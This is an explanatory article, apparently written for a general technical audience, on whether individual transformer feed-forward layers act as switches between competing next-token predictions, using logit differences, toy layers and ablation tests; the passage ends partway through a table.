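# Whether single transformer MLP layers switch between competing next-token predictions

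## What does a feed-forward layer add to a next-token prediction?

A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. Nearly all large models today are transformers, which pass the text through alternating attention and feed-forward layers. Attention layers carry information between places in the text, while feed-forward layers (or MLP layers, for "multilayer perceptron") work on each place separately. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study what trained networks compute, disagree about how to describe what feed-forward layers do. On one description, a single feed-forward layer can act as a switch, with its output favouring one next word in some contexts and a rival word in others. Testing this requires an exact account of what one layer adds to a prediction, which takes little more than dot products and one exponential.

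### From a prompt to two scores

Both " tea" and " coffee" would be good continuations of the prompt "In Kyoto she ordered a cup of". The model first splits the text into tokens, the units it works with. A common word is usually one token and a rarer word several. For example, "Colosseum" is four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a browser tool for non-experts. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

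Each token in the prompt then gets a vector, which is a list of 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2. This vector starts the residual stream at that position. Every layer computes an output from the stream and adds it back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream at any depth as the sum of the original token vector and all the layer outputs so far. A later layer can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its negative.

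The prediction for the next token comes from the last position, which here holds " of". Before the first layer, the vector at that position contains no information about Kyoto. Attention layers bring it there. Each one computes how much weight to give to every earlier position, takes some information from the streams at those positions, and adds the weighted sum to the stream at " of". A feed-forward layer reads only the stream at its own position. If we swap "Kyoto" for "Rome", the vectors at " of" differ between the two prompts only because of what attention has carried over. Without attention, every feed-forward layer would add the same vector at " of" in both prompts, as long as the two city names take the same number of tokens, since position also affects the vector.

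After the last layer comes the unembedding, a matrix that holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of the final residual stream with the vector $u_A$ of token A gives a score, the logit $\ell_A$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_A = \frac{e^{\ell_A}}{\sum_t e^{\ell_t}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{p_A}{p_B} = e^{\ell_A - \ell_B}.$$

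The total cancels out of the ratio. If " coffee" has a logit of 14 and " tea" has a logit of 13, " coffee" is about 2.7 times as probable, and the same is true if the logits are 4 and 3. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues note in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) that logits have no absolute scale. We can therefore compare two competing tokens by their logit difference, $\ell_A - \ell_B$.

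### Inside the layer

Here is the whole of a feed-forward layer in its older form, with $x$ for the residual stream at one position after a normalising step:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{out}\, f(W_{in}\,x + b_{in}) + b_{out}.$$

The matrix $W_{in}$ has one row for each neuron, and there are usually about four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions: 3,072 in each of the twelve layers of the smallest GPT-2. Multiplying $x$ by row $k_i$ and adding a bias gives a number that measures how far the stream points in the direction $k_i$. The function $f$ acts on each of these numbers separately. In the simplest case, ReLU, it replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone; GPT-2 uses a smoothed relative, GELU, whose output dips slightly below zero for some negative inputs. What comes out is the neuron's activation, $a_i(x)$. The second matrix, $W_{out}$, has one column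 $w_i$ for each neuron, and the multiplication amounts to scaling each column by its neuron's activation and adding them all up:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i(x)\, w_i + b_{out}, \qquad a_i(x) = f(k_i \cdot x + b_i).$$

The vectors $k_i$ and $w_i$ and the biases are fixed after training, so only the activations vary from prompt to prompt. The layer multiplies each of its 3,072 vectors $w_i$ by an activation and adds the results. Changing the relative sizes of the activations changes the direction of this sum. The same layer can therefore push the residual stream in one direction after "Kyoto" and in quite another after "Rome".

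### Output vectors as lists of tokens

The idea that these pushes build the prediction piece by piece goes back to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022). In 2021, Geva and other co-authors had described the layers as key–value memories, in which the key $k_i$ matches certain contexts and the value $w_i$ is what the match retrieves. In the 2022 paper, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues studied what the values mean by applying the unembedding directly to them. For any token $t$, this gives a score, $u_t \cdot w_i$, that does not depend on the prompt. The prompt affects only the activation $a_i$. When a neuron adds $a_i w_i$ to the stream, it multiplies the token's probability, before the softmax divides by the total, by $e^{a_i (u_t \cdot w_i)}$.

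Sorting the vocabulary by the fixed score gives each neuron a list of the tokens it promotes most. One list from GPT-2 contains "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi"; another consists of "which", "whose", "whom" and similar words. To measure how common such lists are, Geva and colleagues had graduate students in language processing examine the top 30 tokens of ten randomly drawn output vectors per layer and mark any pattern shared by at least four tokens. In GPT-2, 37% of the top tokens fitted such a pattern, against 16% for random vectors with matching statistics. In a second model, trained on Wikipedia text, the figures were 55.1% and 22.7%. The annotators therefore found more patterns than in random vectors, but most of the top tokens in GPT-2 still fitted none that they could identify. The output of an entire layer was harder to interpret than individual output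 vectors. Leaving aside stopwords and punctuation, only 11.8% of its top tokens in GPT-2 fitted a pattern.

Geva and colleagues also tested whether the lists reflect the vectors' effect on the text a model writes. They picked ten output vectors in GPT-2 that promote harmless, friendly words and held their activations at 3 for every prompt. As the lists would suggest, the share of toxic continuations fell, from 58.5% to 30.8% on a set of prompts that tend to draw out abuse. The model also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, with its perplexity (a measure of how badly it does so) rising from 21.7 to 25.3.

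They also compared cases in which a feed-forward layer moved a token permanently into first place with cases in which the leading token lost its place, using the scores that the ten most influential neurons gave the token. In a 24-layer GPT-2, the rising tokens got a mean score of 1.3, and the highest score from a single neuron averaged 8.5. The falling tokens got a mean score of 0.1. A leading token therefore mostly lost its place because other tokens overtook it, and the layer hardly pushed it down. In the last two layers, however, some neurons pushed hard against the leading token. Ten neurons are a small sample of the 4,096 in a layer, though these ten had the largest outputs.

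Later work has kept this method but questioned the idea that each neuron represents one concept. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, treat most neurons as mixtures of several concepts and search near each weight vector for directions whose scores concentrate on a few tokens. By removing one such direction from a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-2-2B, they could switch off one of the neuron's functions and leave others in place. Researchers still disagree about whether neurons are the right unit to study. The main alternative is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break a model's internal vectors into more interpretable features. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the neurons' own output vectors scored in a similar range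 to sparse autoencoders on a standard set of tests. These scores are weaker evidence of interpretability than they seem, because on one of the tests (finding single features that predict a property of the text) even a model with random weights scored 0.80, compared with 0.83 for the neurons of the trained Gemma-2-2B.

We can ask how much a layer favours one given token over another without settling these questions. The answer is a well-defined number even if nobody can interpret the neurons that produce it.

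### The direct contribution to a logit difference

The final residual stream $r$ is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all attention and feed-forward layers. If the logits were dot products with $r$, one could split each logit into a contribution from each term in that sum. But the model normalises $r$ before the unembedding. GPT-2 subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned offset. The mean subtraction and the gains are the same linear operation every time, so one can absorb them into the unembedding vectors. The offset adds a constant that belongs to no layer. The division complicates the split because $\sigma$ depends on the whole stream, and therefore on every layer.

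The usual remedy, which Ferrando and colleagues set out, is to run the model on the prompt, note the value of $\sigma$, and treat it as a constant. The logit difference then splits into one term per component, and the term for a given feed-forward layer is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\,(u_A - u_B)\cdot \mathrm{MLP}(x).$$

This is the layer's direct contribution to the logit difference. Writers often leave out the $1/\sigma$ and give it as $(u_A - u_B)\cdot \mathrm{MLP}(x)$. A positive value means that the layer's output favours A over B, a negative one that it favours B. (Holding $\sigma$ constant is an approximation, and one of several ways in which the measure can mislead.) Putting in the sum over neurons gives

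$$(u_A - u_B)\cdot \mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i(x)\,\big[(u_A - u_B)\cdot w_i\big] + (u_A - u_B)\cdot b_{out}.$$

Each square bracket is a fixed number, the neuron's lean towards A or B, and the context can only scale it. The last term is a lean of the layer as a whole, and the context affects it only through the division by $\sigma$. A list of the tokens a neuron promotes is not enough to determine its lean. For example, a neuron that promotes drinks raises both " coffee" and " tea", and if it raises them equally, it adds nothing to the difference between them, however strong its activation.

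A toy layer with invented numbers makes this concrete. Let the residual stream have two dimensions, let $\sigma$ be 1 and $b_{out}$ zero, and let the unembedding vectors be (3, 1) for " coffee" and (1, 2) for " tea", so that their difference is (2, −1). The layer has two neurons with ReLU activations:

- Neuron 1 has input vector (1, −0.5), bias 0.5 and output vector (1, 0). Per unit of activation it adds 3 to coffee and 1 to tea, a lean of +2 towards coffee.
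- Neuron 2 has input vector (−0.5, 1), bias 0.5 and output vector (0, 3). It adds 3 to coffee and 6 to tea, a lean of −3.

Suppose that after attention, the residual stream at " of" is (2, 1) in the prompt about Rome and (1, 2) in the prompt about Kyoto.

| | Rome, x = (2, 1) | Kyoto, x = (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation of neuron 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Activation of neuron 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Output of the layer | (2, 1.5) | (0.5, 6) |
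| Added to the logit of " coffee" | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Added to the logit of " tea" | 5 | 12.5 |
| Direct contribution to coffee minus tea | +2.5 | −5 |

The bottom row adds up the neurons' contributions, which gives 2 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = 2.5 for Rome and 0.5 × 2 − 2 × 3 = −5 for Kyoto. The layer therefore multiplies the odds of coffee over tea by about 12 in the Rome prompt and divides them by about 148 in the Kyoto prompt.

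In the coffee row, though, the layer adds exactly 7.5 to the logit in both prompts, so someone who looked only at coffee would conclude that changing the city made no difference. The layer doesn't lower either token's logit in either prompt. It reverses their order only by raising logits, much as in the cases that Geva and colleagues collected. If $\sigma$ had been 2 in both runs, the contributions would have been +1.25 and −2.5, which are half the size with the same signs. Since $\sigma$ is always positive, dividing by it cannot change which token a layer favours, but it does affect comparisons of size across prompts, because each prompt has its own $\sigma$. Whether a change of sign like this one makes the layer a switch also depends on how large a lead the rest of the model gives one token over the other.

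### Gated layers

The toy layer needed two neurons that push in opposite directions because the activation function limits how far one neuron can reverse its effect. A ReLU activation is never negative, and a GELU activation never falls below about −0.17. In a model like GPT-2, therefore, a neuron that pushes towards coffee can favour coffee a lot or hardly at all, but it can favour tea only negligibly. For the layer's contribution to change sign, other neurons or the constant term must push the other way.

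Most current open models use a different layer, and in it this restriction disappears. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, replaced the first half of the feed-forward layer with a product of two parts:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{out}\,\big(f(W_{gate}\,x) \odot (W_{in}\,x)\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and the biases are gone. Each neuron now has two input vectors, one for the gate and one for the linear part, and still a single output vector. To keep the comparison fair Shazeer cut the number of neurons by a third, which paid for the extra matrix, and the gated versions still predicted missing text better than the ReLU layer (a log-perplexity of 1.636 for the variant known as SwiGLU, against 1.677; lower is better). Shazeer had no explanation to offer and credited "divine benevolence". SwiGLU takes its name from the gate function Swish, $z$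 times the logistic sigmoid of $z$, which looks like a ReLU with a shallow dip below zero. It has since become standard: *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use it. Google's Gemma models have a close cousin with GELU in the gate.

The linear part is not clipped, so it can be positive or negative. Suppose a neuron's gate input is 3, which Swish turns into about 2.86. If the linear part is +2 in one context and −2 in another, the activation is about +5.7 in the first and −5.7 in the second. With a lean of +0.5 towards coffee, the neuron contributes +2.86 to the logit difference in the first context and −2.86 in the second. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) points out that the same neuron can therefore add its output vector to the residual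 stream or subtract it, depending on context. The gate can also be weakly negative, which gives four combinations of signs. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), which presents a tool for inspecting such neurons, reports that the four combinations sometimes do quite different things.

Negative activations complicate lists of promoted tokens, because a neuron with a negative activation promotes the tokens at the bottom of its list and suppresses those at the top. The formula for the direct contribution is the same but uses the new activations.

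### Effects through later layers

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, applies the unembedding to the whole residual stream after an intermediate layer. It shows how next tokens would rank if the remaining layers added nothing. In GPT-2, these rankings tend to start as nonsense or shallow guesses and approach the final ranking well before the last layer. The method assumes that intermediate vectors already share the output's coordinates, and *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of the field, gives this assumption as the method's main limitation.

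The direct contribution rests on the same assumption, and it leaves out a layer's effects through later layers. A neuron in the third layer may add a vector that does not directly affect the logits for " coffee" or " tea" but raises the activation of a neuron in the ninth layer that does. In *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026) tried to find out how common this is. They trained a 405-million-parameter model with ungated GELU layers three times and recorded, for every neuron, which contexts activate it, how far its output moves the next-token logits, and how much it changes the input to neurons in later layers. They set the threshold for a noticeable effect on the logits at a quarter of the gap between the two highest ones. About one neuron in twelve passed it, and five in six of those were in the last quarter of the layers. Seven in ten of all neurons stayed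 below the threshold, but neurons in the next layers responded to their output.

The threshold applies to individual neurons, and a layer of this model has 4,096 of them, so many small effects could still add up to a large direct contribution from the layer. Even so, the position of the few strong neurons suggests that the measure can be trusted to capture most of a layer's effect near the top of the stack, where little remains between the layer and the logits. An early layer could have a direct contribution close to zero and still have a large influence on which token comes out ahead.

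## What would it mean for one layer to switch between two tokens?

The toy layer of the previous section favoured " coffee" in the prompt about Rome and " tea" in the prompt about Kyoto. Calling a layer a switch claims more than that, and requires all of the following:

- The layer's contribution to the logit difference is positive in some contexts and negative in others.
- The contribution is large enough to change which of the two tokens wins.
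- The layer computes this change from the context, and does not merely pass on a preference that its input already contains.
- The account names the feature of the context that triggers the change, and predicts from it what the layer will do in new prompts.

A layer can fail any one of these conditions while meeting the others, and a less interesting description then usually fits. The layer may have a constant preference, vary only in how strongly it favors one token, amplify whichever token is already ahead, or be one of many layers that each add a little.

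### A switch made of two neurons

Let $c$ be a number that attention has written into the residual stream at " of". It is positive if the earlier text is set in Italy, negative if it is set in Japan, and close to zero if the setting is unclear. Before the layer acts, " coffee" leads " tea" by 1 logit in every setting. For simplicity, assume that this is the last layer and that the normalising constant is 1. If the layer adds 2 to this lead, " coffee" leads by 3 logits and gets 95% of the two tokens' combined probability. If the layer subtracts 2, " tea" leads by 1 logit and gets 73%.

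Two ReLU neurons and a constant are enough to build such a layer. The first neuron becomes active when $c$ rises above −0.5 and adds 4 to the logit difference per unit of activation. The second becomes active above 0.5 and subtracts 4 per unit. The constant term leans towards tea by 2. Together they contribute

$$m(c) = 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(c+0.5) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(c-0.5) - 2.$$

Below −0.5, both neurons output zero, so the contribution is −2. Between −0.5 and 0.5, the first neuron raises the contribution steadily from −2 to +2. Above 0.5, the second neuron cancels any further increase from the first, so the contribution stays at +2 however Italian the text becomes.

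The table compares this layer with four others. Each cell gives the layer's contribution to coffee minus tea, with coffee's final share of the two tokens' probability in brackets. The linear layer contributes $c$. The one-sided layer has a single neuron, which pushes towards tea when $c$ is negative and does nothing otherwise. The constant layer contributes −2 in every context. The amplifier adds a copy of the incoming lead, which is always 1 here.

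| c | Two neurons | Linear | One-sided | Constant | Amplifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −2 (27%) | −2 (27%) | −2 (27%) | −2 (27%) | +1 (88%) |
| −1 | −2 (27%) | −1 (50%) | −1 (50%) | −2 (27%) | +1 (88%) |
| −0.25 | −1 (50%) | −0.25 (68%) | −0.25 (68%) | −2 (27%) | +1 (88%) |
| 0 | 0 (73%) | 0 (73%) | 0 (73%) | −2 (27%) | +1 (88%) |
| 0.25 | +1 (88%) | +0.25 (78%) | 0 (73%) | −2 (27%) | +1 (88%) |
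| 1 | +2 (95%) | +1 (88%) | 0 (73%) | −2 (27%) | +1 (88%) |
| 2 | +2 (95%) | +2 (95%) | 0 (73%) | −2 (27%) | +1 (88%) |

Trained models contain pairs of neurons that oppose each other in this way. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, found one neuron in GPT-2 that promotes singular nouns after "this" or "that", and another in the same layer that promotes plural nouns after "these" or "those". The researchers averaged the neurons' contributions over many sentences but did not intervene on the neurons. The averages show that the two neurons have opposite effects, but not whether the layer changes which noun the model ranks higher.

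### Sign and winner

In the two-neuron column, the contribution changes sign at $c = 0$, but the winner changes at $c = -0.25$. At $c = -0.1$, for example, the layer pushes towards tea by 0.4 logits, but coffee still wins. If coffee had been 3 logits ahead before this layer's contribution, adding +2 or −2 would have left it ahead by 5 or 1, so the contribution could have changed sign without changing the prediction. If the rest of the model gives coffee the same lead $d$ in two contexts, and the layer adds $m_1$ in one and $m_2$ in the other, the winner changes only if $d + m_1$ and $d + m_2$ have opposite signs. In a real model, $d$ also includes the contributions of later layers, which may depend on what this layer adds.

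The one-sided layer never favours coffee, yet coffee wins when $c$ is above −1 and tea wins when it is below. The preference for coffee comes entirely from the rest of the model, and this layer varies only in how strongly it pushes towards tea. It arguably settles the outcome just as much as the two-neuron layer does, and in everyday English it might be the better example of a switch, since a light switch only supplies current or withholds it. The difference between the two layers matters for reading the literature, because some of the switches that researchers report also vary only in strength. In the last layer of GPT-2 Small, for example, *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (Balogh, 2026) found a nearly binary pattern of neurons that tracks how much the layer does, not which token it favours.

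Even the constant layer can look like a switch if the incoming lead varies between prompts. It always adds −2 to coffee's lead over tea, so it puts tea ahead in a prompt where coffee led by 1 but leaves coffee ahead in a prompt where coffee led by 3.

A change in the leading candidate is also weak evidence because it is very common. Geva and colleagues found that in 1,996 of 2,000 examples, at least one feed-forward layer of a 24-layer GPT-2 displaced the leading candidate. If that were enough to make a layer a switch, almost every prediction would involve one.

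Researchers who intervene on models often measure the two effects separately. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), which studies a task where the model has to choose between two names, reports both the fractional drop in the logit difference and the share of predictions that flip, and treats the drop as the better measure of an intervention's success. The drop is a sensible measure for finding components that matter at all, but a claim that a layer switches between tokens also needs evidence of flips. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, points out that when a model always writes its most probable token, an intervention that never changes which token is most probable leaves the text identical.

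Like the neuron that promotes drinks in general, a whole layer can raise the logits of all the candidates without favoring one over another. In the multiple-choice experiments in *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), feed-forward outputs raised the logits of all the answer choices, with a large increase at layer 29, but they contributed almost nothing to the logit difference. The difference came from attention at layers 26, 27 and 29.

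### Sign changes without a threshold

The word "switch" suggests a threshold, a value of $c$ at which the layer's behaviour changes abruptly. The linear layer has no threshold, since doubling $c$ doubles its contribution, but it still changes both the sign and the winner. It therefore meets the first two conditions as well as the two-neuron layer does. A researcher who finds opposite signs in Rome and Kyoto has not yet found anything like an if–then rule, and the layer's nonlinear function may have nothing to do with the result.

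This matters in practice because some real feed-forward layers are close to linear. Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, computed the best linear map (plus a constant) from each layer's inputs to its outputs and measured how much of the output's variance it explained on held-out text. In the smallest GPT-2, the map explained 99.6% of the variance for the third layer, 22% for the ninth and 71% for the last. Pythia-160m has the same size and activation function but a quite different profile. The map explained 99% of the variance for its last layer, so a sign change in that layer would probably depend little on a threshold.

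The "probably" is there because the measure weights each output dimension by its variance. Whipp notes that one dimension of GPT-2's feed-forward output has about 100 times the median variance. A linear map can therefore score well by fitting a few high-variance dimensions and still do badly along the direction that separates coffee from tea. Finding out whether a particular switch has a threshold requires plotting its contribution to the logit difference between the two tokens against $c$.

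*Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) reports on predicting when a layer needs its nonlinear part and when a linear approximation would be accurate enough. In one late layer of GPT-2 Medium, context predicts this about as well as the full input does, and better than the identity of the current token, but all three predictions are weak. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, context scores 0.605, the full input 0.609 and the token alone 0.567. A layer could also need its nonlinear part for reasons unrelated to any given pair of tokens.

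### Gradual logits and abrupt probabilities

Plotting probabilities instead of logits makes thresholds appear where there are none. Suppose coffee's logit lead over tea rises from −6 to 6 in steps of 2. Coffee's share of their combined probability goes from 0.2% to 1.8%, 12%, 50%, 88%, 98.2% and 99.8%. The first and last steps each add less than 2 percentage points, while the two middle steps add 38 each. A linear layer that changes the logit difference enough will therefore produce a curve that is flat, then steep, then flat again, as people expect of a switch.

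Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) also warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. Their example is GPT-2 Medium on a prompt about the city in which the Eiffel Tower stands. The probability jumps around layer 17, where the logit difference rises only modestly, but the rank of the correct answer jumps around layer 15. Someone looking at probabilities would therefore pick a different decisive layer than someone looking at ranks, and the logit difference gives no strong reason to single out either.

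The choice of measure can also change which parts of a prompt seem important. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) studied factual recall by copying feed-forward outputs from one run of GPT-2 XL into another. The relative effect at the last token of the subject was 4.33 when measured in probability and 1.22 in logit difference.

A jump in the logits themselves is better evidence of a threshold. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) looked for one in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*. They took pairs of prompts, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" at the end, and moved the residual stream after the first layer of Qwen2-0.5B in small steps from one prompt's vector to the other's. The model's final vector before the softmax hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed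 again. The logit difference between the two prompts' top predictions behaved similarly. In models with random weights, the change was nearly linear, so the jumps come from training.

Transformers can therefore have real thresholds, but we can't attribute one to a particular layer from this experiment, because the jump reflects everything that happens after the first layer. In the last layer alone, hundreds or thousands of gates changed sign while the output crossed what looked like a single boundary. Starting from layer 7 of a larger model made the jump smoother but did not remove it. A sharp change in the output could come from one layer with a steep response or from many layers that each sharpen the response a little.

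### One share of a sum

Ten layers could give tea the same final lead as the two-neuron layer if each contributed −0.2 in the Kyoto prompt. Coffee would start 1 ahead, the tokens would be level after the fifth layer, and tea would take the lead at the sixth and finish 1 ahead. The sixth layer would contribute no more than any of the others, even though the lead changes there, and removing any one layer would still leave tea ahead by 0.8. If each layer also contributed +0.2 in the Rome prompt, all ten would change sign with context, but none would be a switch.

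Heimersheim and Nanda warn that yes-or-no measures produce this mistake systematically. Many components usually contribute to a prediction, and a measure that records only which token wins may give all the credit to the component that happens to push the total past zero.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) gives an example in which each layer's share is small. Evidence from the residual stream suggested that something in the late layers was suppressing the correct answer, and feed-forward layers 28 to 35 were suspected. Patching their outputs at the final token, over 160 pairs of prompts, had small effects of mixed sign. At layer 27, just below the suspected range, the effect on the log-probability of the correct answer was −0.121 in one direction of the comparison and +0.078 in the other. Both effects were statistically significant but small,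 and no single layer came close to explaining the suppression.

### Amplifiers and inherited preferences

In the table above, the amplifier looks like a layer with a constant preference for coffee, because coffee always arrives 1 ahead. If the earlier layers instead put coffee ahead by 1 in the Rome prompt and tea ahead by 1 in the Kyoto prompt, the amplifier contributes +1 in Rome and −1 in Kyoto. Its contribution changes sign with context and always favors the eventual winner, but that token would have won anyway. An amplifier that adds $g$ times the incoming lead $d$, with $g$ positive, leaves a final lead of $(1+g)d$, which has the same sign as $d$. The two-neuron layer, with $c$ at 1, adds +2 whether coffee arrives 1 ahead or 1 behind, so it reverses the order when coffee is behind.

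Telling the two apart requires changing either the context or the incoming lead while keeping the other fixed. Two ordinary prompts, such as the ones about Rome and Kyoto, usually differ in both.

Heimersheim and Nanda argue that a component can easily add a fixed amount to a logit difference but cannot easily multiply it by, say, 1.5, as an amplifier would. They allow exceptions when a component's output depends on the difference in its input. The weights of many neurons suggest such a dependence. Gerstner and Schütze compared the directions that neurons detect with the directions they write to in 12 models with gated layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, about a quarter of all neurons write roughly along a direction they detect. Most of these reinforce that direction if a second condition also holds, and these reinforcing neurons dominate in the early-middle layers. In the last few layers, the balance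 shifts towards neurons that write the opposite of what they detect, which would weaken a leading token.

One neuron in OLMo-7B promotes " review" when the residual stream already points to " review", as an amplifier would. Another affects " when" if the stream does not yet represent that token, promoting it if the stream contains time-related words and suppressing it if they are missing. This second neuron is close to a switch, although it acts on one token rather than a pair. Gerstner and Schütze classified neurons by the angles between their weight vectors and left experiments that remove the neurons for later. They also found that a neuron's input and output directions are seldom identical. For example, a neuron that detects "Ireland" and writes "Dublin" would count as reinforcing even though it adds new information.

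For whole layers, *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) supports something like the amplifier reading. In one model, suppressing feed-forward contributions changed how concentrated the final probabilities were, while suppressing attention had little effect on this. The paper proposes that feed-forward layers stabilise and sharpen the output, but the results fit that interpretation only partly. Suppressing the feed-forward contribution in shallow layers often made the probabilities more spread out, as removing an amplifier should. In some middle and deep layers, it made them too concentrated, so those layers seem to reduce the leading tokens' probabilities. Concentration doesn't show which token is most probable, so a switch could have occurred in either case.

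A preference can also reach the layer in a form that does not yet affect the logits. Suppose an attention layer has already combined the setting with the rest of the prompt, selected tea, and stored the result along a direction orthogonal to both tokens' unembedding vectors. Before the feed-forward layer, coffee's logit would then be 1 higher than tea's in both prompts, and the layer would convert the stored result into a contribution of −2 to that difference. Measured by the logits, the feed-forward layer does the switching, but it would be fairer to say that it translates a selection made earlier in the model.

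The line between translating and computing is not sharp, because a feed-forward layer can respond only to what is in its input, and in the toy example attention produces $c$. How specific the input information is helps distinguish the two. Whether a story is set in Italy or Japan affects currencies, names and food as well as drinks, so a layer that uses the setting to predict tea has done some computation. If the input already encodes "tea, not coffee", the layer has little left to compute.

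Finding the information in a layer also doesn't show that the layer does the switching. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that refuses some requests. If a layer's activations predict refusal, we can conclude that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it. Something in an earlier layer could be causing both the activations and the refusal.

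### Naming the trigger

GPT-2's vocabulary contains more than a billion pairs of tokens, so for almost any layer, a long enough search should find a pair and two prompts for which the layer's contribution changes sign by a clear margin. Finding such an example explains very little unless we also specify what $c$ is.

According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), a falsifiable claim needs a stable causal unit, interventions with predictable effects, and clear criteria for success or failure. Many current interpretations fall short because the same intervention has different effects on similar inputs. If $c$ represents the setting in the coffee layer, the contribution should be about −2 for both Kyoto and Osaka and about +2 for Turin, with the same signs in stories that never name a city. If the contribution is −2 for Kyoto but +2 for Osaka, the trigger is narrower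 than the setting, perhaps the word "Kyoto" itself. The layer might still be a switch, but the claim that $c$ represents the setting would be wrong.

A plausible trigger can pass many tests and still be wrong. Eftekharizadeh studied a different question, whether a model uses the cue that caused its answer when it explains that answer. The study separates four easily confused properties of a variable, which can be present in the model, attributable to certain components, open to perturbation, and causally used. In one model, a direction in the internal vectors recovered the cue's identity almost perfectly, and intervening on it had a clear effect. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76% of that effect, so most of the effect did not depend on what the direction supposedly represented.

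Eftekharizadeh fixed the controls and decision rules in advance and ran each final test once, on held-back items. Doing the same for a proposed switch means writing down the expected sign and rough size of the contribution for each new prompt before running any of them. Success would still support a claim only about prompts like those in the test, because a layer that behaves as predicted in a hundred sentences about cafés may do something else in a recipe. Joshi and colleagues stress that an intervention supports conclusions about the set of prompts on which researchers measured its effect.

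## How can a switching claim be tested?

Suppose a researcher believes that one late layer makes a model choose between " coffee" and " tea" depending on whether a story is set in Italy or Japan. The usual tests are to measure what the layer adds in each setting, remove its output, copy its output from one prompt into another, repeat these steps on single neurons, and vary the layer's input in small steps. No single test covers all four conditions for a switch, and some tests give the same result for a switch as for an amplifier.

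### Prompts and a first measurement

A test starts with minimal pairs of prompts, such as "In Rome she ordered a cup of" and "In Kyoto she ordered a cup of". The two city names should take the same number of tokens, and the model should rank the competing drinks differently after each prompt. Some researchers instead corrupt a single prompt in other ways. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* found that the choice of corruption method can change the results, so it should be fixed in advance.

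The researcher then splits the pairs, using one part to choose the layer, the neurons and the expected effects, and holding out the rest for the final test. The held-out pairs test the fourth condition, the named trigger, so they should include new cities and reworded sentences.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next-token prediction in 21% of cases. An unexpected winner in a held-out prompt is therefore not enough to refute the claim about the layer. The layer may have contributed exactly what the researcher predicted while the lead from the rest of the model changed. Recording both the layer's contribution and that lead shows whether this happened or the claim about the layer was wrong.

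Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, propose a score for consistency across paraphrases. If $s$ is the effect of an intervention on the layer in each paraphrase, the score is

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(s)}{\mathrm{mean}(s^2)}.$$

Effects of 2, 2, 1 and −1 have a variance of 1.5 and a mean square of 2.5, which gives a score of 0.4. Testing for a switch requires computing the score separately for each setting. A perfect switch, with an effect of +2 in every Italian prompt and −2 in every Japanese one, would get the worst possible score, 0, on the mixed set. Any average over both settings can hide a switch in the same way.

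Measuring the layer's direct contribution to the logit difference takes one ordinary run per prompt. If the contribution has opposite signs in the two settings on held-out prompts, the first condition is met. Subtracting the contribution from the final logit difference gives a prediction of which token would win without the layer. This prediction could be wrong, because later layers might behave differently if the layer's output were missing.

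### Removing the layer's output

Ablating the layer tests that forecast. Zero ablation replaces the layer's output with zeros, mean ablation with its average output over a set of prompts, and resample ablation with its output on another prompt. The table shows how much the choice matters for the toy layers from the previous section, with the Rome prompt at $c = 2$ and the Kyoto prompt at $c = -2$. Coffee enters each layer 1 logit ahead of tea on both prompts, except in the amplifier, where its incoming lead is +1 for Rome and −1 for Kyoto. The amplifier adds twice that lead. Each cell gives coffee's final lead over tea, first for Rome and then for Kyoto.

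| | Undisturbed | Zero ablation | Mean ablation | Outputs exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-neuron switch | +3, −1 | +1, +1 | +1, +1 | −1, +3 |
| One-sided layer | +1, −1 | +1, +1 | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
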